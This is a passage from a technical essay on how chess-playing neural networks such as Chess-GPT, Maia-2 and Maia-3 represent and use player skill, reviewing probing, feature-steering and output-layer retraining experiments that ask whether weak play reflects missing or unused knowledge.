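| Lowers the temperature | Usually worse for both groups | Rises |
| Repairs a disturbance | Little change, since ordinary games need no repair | Little change |
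| Changes style | Better for players with that style, whatever their rating | Depends on the style |

Lowering the temperature should usually worsen the predictions because training already matches the probabilities to how often people choose each move. Subtracting the vector provides a second check. If subtraction lowers the network's estimate of skill, the network should get better at predicting weak players' moves, whereas ordinary damage would make it worse at predicting everyone's.

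To separate skill from style, the experimenter would also need to rebuild the vector from matched pairs of positions, one from a strong player's game and one from a weak player's, with the same opening, similar material and similar Stockfish evaluations. If this vector still improved predictions of strong players and worsened predictions of weak ones, any remaining differences in style would have to be subtle. Karvonen has published his networks, games and code, so none of these tests would require training a new chess model.

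## Maia-2: whether weak play means missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Adding a skill vector made Chess-GPT win more games without further training, so a network that plays weakly may still be capable of stronger moves. *Playing Dumb*, a November 2026 paper by Difan Jiao and three colleagues at the University of Toronto, tests this idea on Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves. Unlike Chess-GPT, which has to work out the position from a list of moves, Maia-2 receives the current position as input. It also receives both players' ratings, so the experimenter sets the skill level and the network doesn't have to infer it.

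Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, trained a single network on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move a player of a given rating would make, mistakes included. Because the rating is an input, an experimenter can keep the position and the weights fixed, change only the rating, and attribute any change in the predicted move to the rating. An earlier system, Maia, used a separate network for each rating level, and its predictions changed erratically from one level to the next. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2.

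### How the rating enters the network

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. A convolutional network first turns the position into eight feature maps, which are grids of numbers covering the board. Each map becomes one token for two transformer blocks. The rating has no effect before these blocks.

In attention, each token has a query and a key, and a token takes in more information from tokens whose keys match its query. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

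query = (query from the position) + (vectors for the two players' ratings) · W,

where W is a learned matrix. Suppose a token's query is (1, 0). One feature map, for chances to attack, has the key (1, 0), and another, for threats to the player's own pieces, has the key (0, 2). The dot products are 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 73% of the attention for attack and 27% for threats. If a high rating adds (0, 1) to the query, the dot products become 1 and 2, and the two percentages swap. The feature maps are the same as before, but the threats now count for more.

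After the second block, the network averages its tokens into one vector of 1,024 numbers. An output layer, which is the same for every rating, turns this vector into a score for each move. In tests by Tang and colleagues, changing the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating changed it up to 6% of the time.

Its successor, Maia-3, handles ratings more simply. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, replaced the 11 vectors with a straight line between a "weak" vector and a "strong" one:

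vector for rating k = (1 − k/5000) · weak + (k/5000) · strong.

In Maia-3, raising the rating by 1,000 points always adds the same vector, one-fifth of the difference between the strong and weak vectors. This resembles Karvonen's skill vector, except that Maia-3 learned to use its direction during training. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where Maia-2 predicts 52.0%. The two networks differ in many other ways, but a single direction is evidently enough for a good skill input.

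### Two hypotheses and a million blunders

Jiao and colleagues compare two explanations for weak play at low ratings. The encoding hypothesis is that a low rating makes the network represent relevant facts, such as an attack on a knight, less reliably. The use hypothesis is that the network represents these facts equally well at low ratings, but they influence its choice of move less.

Suppose t is how strongly a network's activations represent a threat to its knight, u is how much that threat counts in choosing a move, and the network saves the knight when t × u is greater than 1. At a high rating, t = 2 and u = 1, so the network saves the knight. A low rating could reduce the product to 0.5 by cutting t to 0.5 or by cutting u to 0.25. The network loses the knight in both cases, so we can't tell from its moves alone whether t or u changed.

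The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating levels. They kept the 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 predicts a weaker move at the lowest rating, then switches to Stockfish's best move at some higher rating and never switches back. From these, they selected the 1.15 million where the prediction at the lowest rating is a blunder, meaning a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

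Maia-2 finds the best move in every selected position when set to the highest rating, so its weights must contain the knowledge needed to find it. The open question is how much of that knowledge is still present in the activations when the rating is low.

### Reading 172 concepts

The researchers wrote rules to label each position for 172 chess concepts. Most concern a single square, such as whether the opponent has a piece on d5 with more attackers than defenders. The rest cover forks, pins, the safety of kings and queens, and features such as open files. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated prediction deals with at least one concept that the low-rated prediction does not.

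They then trained a linear probe for each combination of concept, rating level and transformer block. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating levels.

This alone doesn't rule out a weaker signal at low ratings. In the example above, a probe trained on low-rated activations could learn to classify t = 0.5 as a threat and still be accurate. A better test is to train a probe at one rating and apply it unchanged at another, since a probe trained on threats with t = 2 may miss t = 0.5. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. The representation therefore changes somewhat with rating, but far too little to explain why the network blunders in all these positions at the lowest rating.

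The architecture makes this stability less surprising. The convolutional network processes the position before the rating has any effect, and the residual stream carries its results through both blocks. If the feature maps encode which squares are attacked, a later probe can read this information at any rating, unless a block erases it. Probes on the tokens entering the first block would show how much of the 96% comes from the convolutional network.

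Tang and colleagues had also probed Maia-2, with less uniform results. Their probes recovered simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, about equally well at all ratings. But they recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high ratings than at low ones, and less well after the skill-aware blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the drop after these blocks may reflect an adjustment for human imperfection.

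The results from the two sets of probes are compatible, because all 172 concepts in the later study can be read directly from the current board. They don't cover planning several moves ahead, which Jiao and colleagues leave to future work. At a low rating, Maia-2 may represent an attacked knight well but lose information about what will happen if the player ignores the attack. The probes are strong evidence against the encoding hypothesis for simple facts, but only weak evidence against it for judgements that depend on what happens next.

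Litman's experiments on Maia-3 give a reason to think that gap matters. One attention head in an early layer contributes about the same amount to the score of a fork at every rating. Two heads in later layers contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at a rating of 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect of all heads. At low ratings, these later heads may compute less, or they may compute the same thing but have less influence on the move. Switching heads off can't distinguish between these possibilities. More than half of the shift towards deeper layers for knight forks occurs between 700 and 1100, a range that Maia-2 treats as a single category.

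### Recovering the best move

Jiao and colleagues tested the use hypothesis by trying to get the best moves out of Maia-2 while keeping its rating input low. Entering a higher rating would have been the direct equivalent of adding Karvonen's skill vector.

Their main method retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate copy of the layer for each of 71 concepts to choose the best move at all 11 ratings. For each concept, they used only positions where the best move deals with that concept and the move predicted at the lowest rating doesn't. The rest of the network stayed frozen, so its activations and the probes' readings of them could not change.

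The other method, feature steering, left all the weights alone. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the second block's output and found the features that best indicate each concept. As the network processed a position, they then amplified the activity of up to 20 such features by a factor of up to 20. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features. These are the shares of best moves on positions that the researchers had held back from training:

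| Rating input | No change | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 14.4% is not Maia-2's usual accuracy for weak players, because the selection rule keeps only positions where the model's prediction is wrong at the lowest of the 11 levels. All the correct answers in the first row therefore come from the next level up. At the lowest level, a disturbance can only help, so the random control is essential.

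However, that control is weaker than it seems, because multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero. Most features in a random handful drawn from 16,384 will probably be inactive in any given position, while a concept's features are likely to be active when the concept is present. So the random edits were probably much smaller than the concept edits. They did have some effect, perhaps because the procedure also replaces eight separate token outputs with one averaged and rebuilt vector. A stronger control would amplify features that are active in the position but indicate some other concept.

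Feature steering also changes how strongly the network represents a fact, not just how it uses it. Amplifying the feature for an attacked knight makes the attack stand out more in the activations, which raises t in the earlier example. Average probe accuracy rose by 0.86 points after steering. The researchers call accuracy practically unchanged because the rise is within a one-point margin, but it is larger than the typical variation of 0.57 points across ratings. The gain from 14.4% to 42.7% shows that these features can influence the move at a low rating, but not that the low rating had left them at full strength.

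### Whether retraining reveals knowledge or adds it

The jump to 82.8% is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that training on good examples can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), we can't tell from better accuracy after fine-tuning whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, because both can produce the same improvement.

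The experiment limited how much the output layer could have learned. The layer can only add up the 1,024 numbers with different weights, so it can't calculate the consequences of a move. It was tested on new positions, so it couldn't succeed by memorising answers. The correct answers were also moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest rating.

Jiao and colleagues tested each retrained layer on positions for other concepts to check whether retraining had simply produced a better player. From the second rating band upwards, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original. As a second control, they trained layers only on activations from the highest rating and used them at lower ratings. Accuracy in the lowest band was still 80.0%, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on training with low-rated activations.

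Neither control removes a hint created by how the positions were selected. For the concept "the opponent's piece on d5 has too few defenders", the selected positions are those where the best move deals with this weakness, typically by capturing on d5. A layer trained on them can learn to raise the score of every move that ends on d5, and the test includes only positions where such a move is likely to be right. This gives it an advantage over the original layer. A layer that learned this shortcut would also do badly on other concepts, as the retrained layers did.

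Training at the highest rating fits this explanation too. Maia-2 already chooses the best move in all those positions, so the training can only make it more confident in those moves. Raising the scores of all captures on d5 would be an easy way to do that, and the extra confidence could outweigh the effect of a low rating. Each layer could also have learned to use detailed information about the position, as the researchers believe, and both explanations could be partly true.

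To measure the value of the hint, an experimenter could take the original network at a low rating, discard every move that doesn't deal with the concept, and choose the highest-scoring move that remains. If this reached nearly 80%, the retrained layers would have added little beyond the hint.

Another test would use positions where Maia-2 blunders at every rating. If a retrained output layer found the best move about as often in these positions as in others, its success would not be evidence that the network could find the move before retraining. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends a similar comparison for probes, between a real task and one that only the probe itself could have learned.

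The evidence still favours the use hypothesis for simple facts about the board. The probes recover those facts at every rating, and a linear layer can choose much better moves from the same activations when given information about which kind of fact matters. At a low rating, the network may lack the judgement that the attacked knight matters more than anything else in the position. Whether that is missing or unused knowledge depends partly on whether "knowledge" includes a sense of what is important.

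Jiao and colleagues argue that evaluating a model under one condition can understate what it could do with knowledge it retains. They don't take the 82.8% to mean that Maia-2 normally adjusts its skill in the output layer, since the rating enters earlier, or that changes in how it uses its knowledge are the only mechanism. They add that their experiments don't show that language models work the same way, or that weak answers are a sign of deliberate concealment.

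### When the network has to infer skill

The distinction between encoding and use, and the methods for testing it, also apply to Chess-GPT. Karvonen's suggestion that skill affects the choice among candidate moves in the last layers is a version of the hypothesis that weak play comes from unused knowledge. An experimenter could test it by probing Chess-GPT for attacked pieces with and without the skill vector. If the probes were equally accurate but the moves improved, the vector would be changing how the network uses the information it encodes about the board.

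The result itself is harder to apply to Chess-GPT, which has two sources of weak play that Maia-2 lacks. Its estimate of the players' skill can be wrong, as may happen after random openings, and so can its representation of where the pieces are. In the second case, the model lacks the correct position, and no change to the output layer could restore it.

In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) studied this second problem in transformers that receive a rating and a list of UCI moves but no board. They argue that playing strength can't exceed the weaker of two abilities, tracking the position and choosing a good move. A network learns to choose moves better from strong players' games, but it needs the unusual positions in weak players' games to learn tracking.

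A 28-million-parameter network trained only on strong players' games made illegal moves 1.82% of the time, compared with 1.06% for the network trained on players of all levels. It predicted human moves better in the opening but worse in the middlegame, and it lost a match to the other network. A linear probe correctly recovered 92.3% of the board's squares from it, compared with 93.4% from the other network, and most of that gap came from non-standard positions.

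Increasing the network to 120 million parameters cut illegal moves to 0.22%. Giving strong players' games up to 20 times as much weight in training, without removing the others, raised illegal moves to 0.26%. But the weighted network beat the unweighted network of the same size by 41 wins to 24, with 35 draws, and reached a rating of 2570 in very fast games on Lichess.

Li and Jiang treat every illegal move as a failure of tracking, which is too simple because the taxi network made illegal turns while its activations still encoded the right intersection. But the probe results support the same conclusion without relying on this assumption.

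Including a rating in the input doesn't guarantee control over skill. When they trained another network with strong players' games weighted up to 200 times as heavily, the 2600 setting beat the 1200 setting by only 17 wins to 16. With the milder weighting, the score was 27 to 13. A network that learns almost nothing from weak players gains little from using the rating.

Maia-2 could help explain Chess-GPT's collapse after random openings. An experimenter could fix Maia-2's rating at a high level and have it play from the same random positions. Maia-2 doesn't receive the moves that led to a position, so those moves can't lower its rating or make it lose track of a piece. Any loss of strength beyond what the positions themselves cause would come mainly from their unfamiliarity. If Maia-2 lost far less than the 420 points Chess-GPT lost, then errors in Chess-GPT's estimate of the player's skill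 or in its tracking of the pieces would be the more likely cause of most of the collapse.

### One vector per player

*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, which gives each player a vector instead of a rating, covers 47,864 Lichess players. Its base model learned from all their games. The researchers then froze that model and added a set of small weight changes, called adapters, which all the players share. Each player's vector contains 256 numbers that determine how strongly each adapter acts:

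weights for a player = base weights + (the player's mixture of adapters).

The vectors capture much more than strength. Given 100 games, the method identified the right player among 47,864 in 94.4% of cases. Conditioning on a player's vector also raised average move-prediction accuracy from 54.4% for the base model to 59.0%.

In the interpolation from weak to strong players, each intermediate version played 1,000 games against the strong one. The win rate rose roughly linearly until the two were about equal, so the first steps added more Elo points than the later ones.

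The weak and strong versions share a base model and adapters, and differ only in a vector of 256 numbers. In that sense, the weak version already contains what it needs for stronger play. But the vector changes weights throughout the network, so it could alter which facts the network represents as well as how it uses them. The win rates can't separate these effects. A better test would be to train a probe on the strong version and apply it to the weak one.

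Interpolation changes style along with strength. *Matilda* (2026) addresses this by starting from a model that is already given the player's rating and learning each style vector as a correction to its predictions. Because the model already accounts for rating, the correction should contain little information about strength. With the same approach, an experimenter could remove the directions that distinguish players of equal rating from Chess-GPT's skill vector and measure how much of the vector's effect remains.
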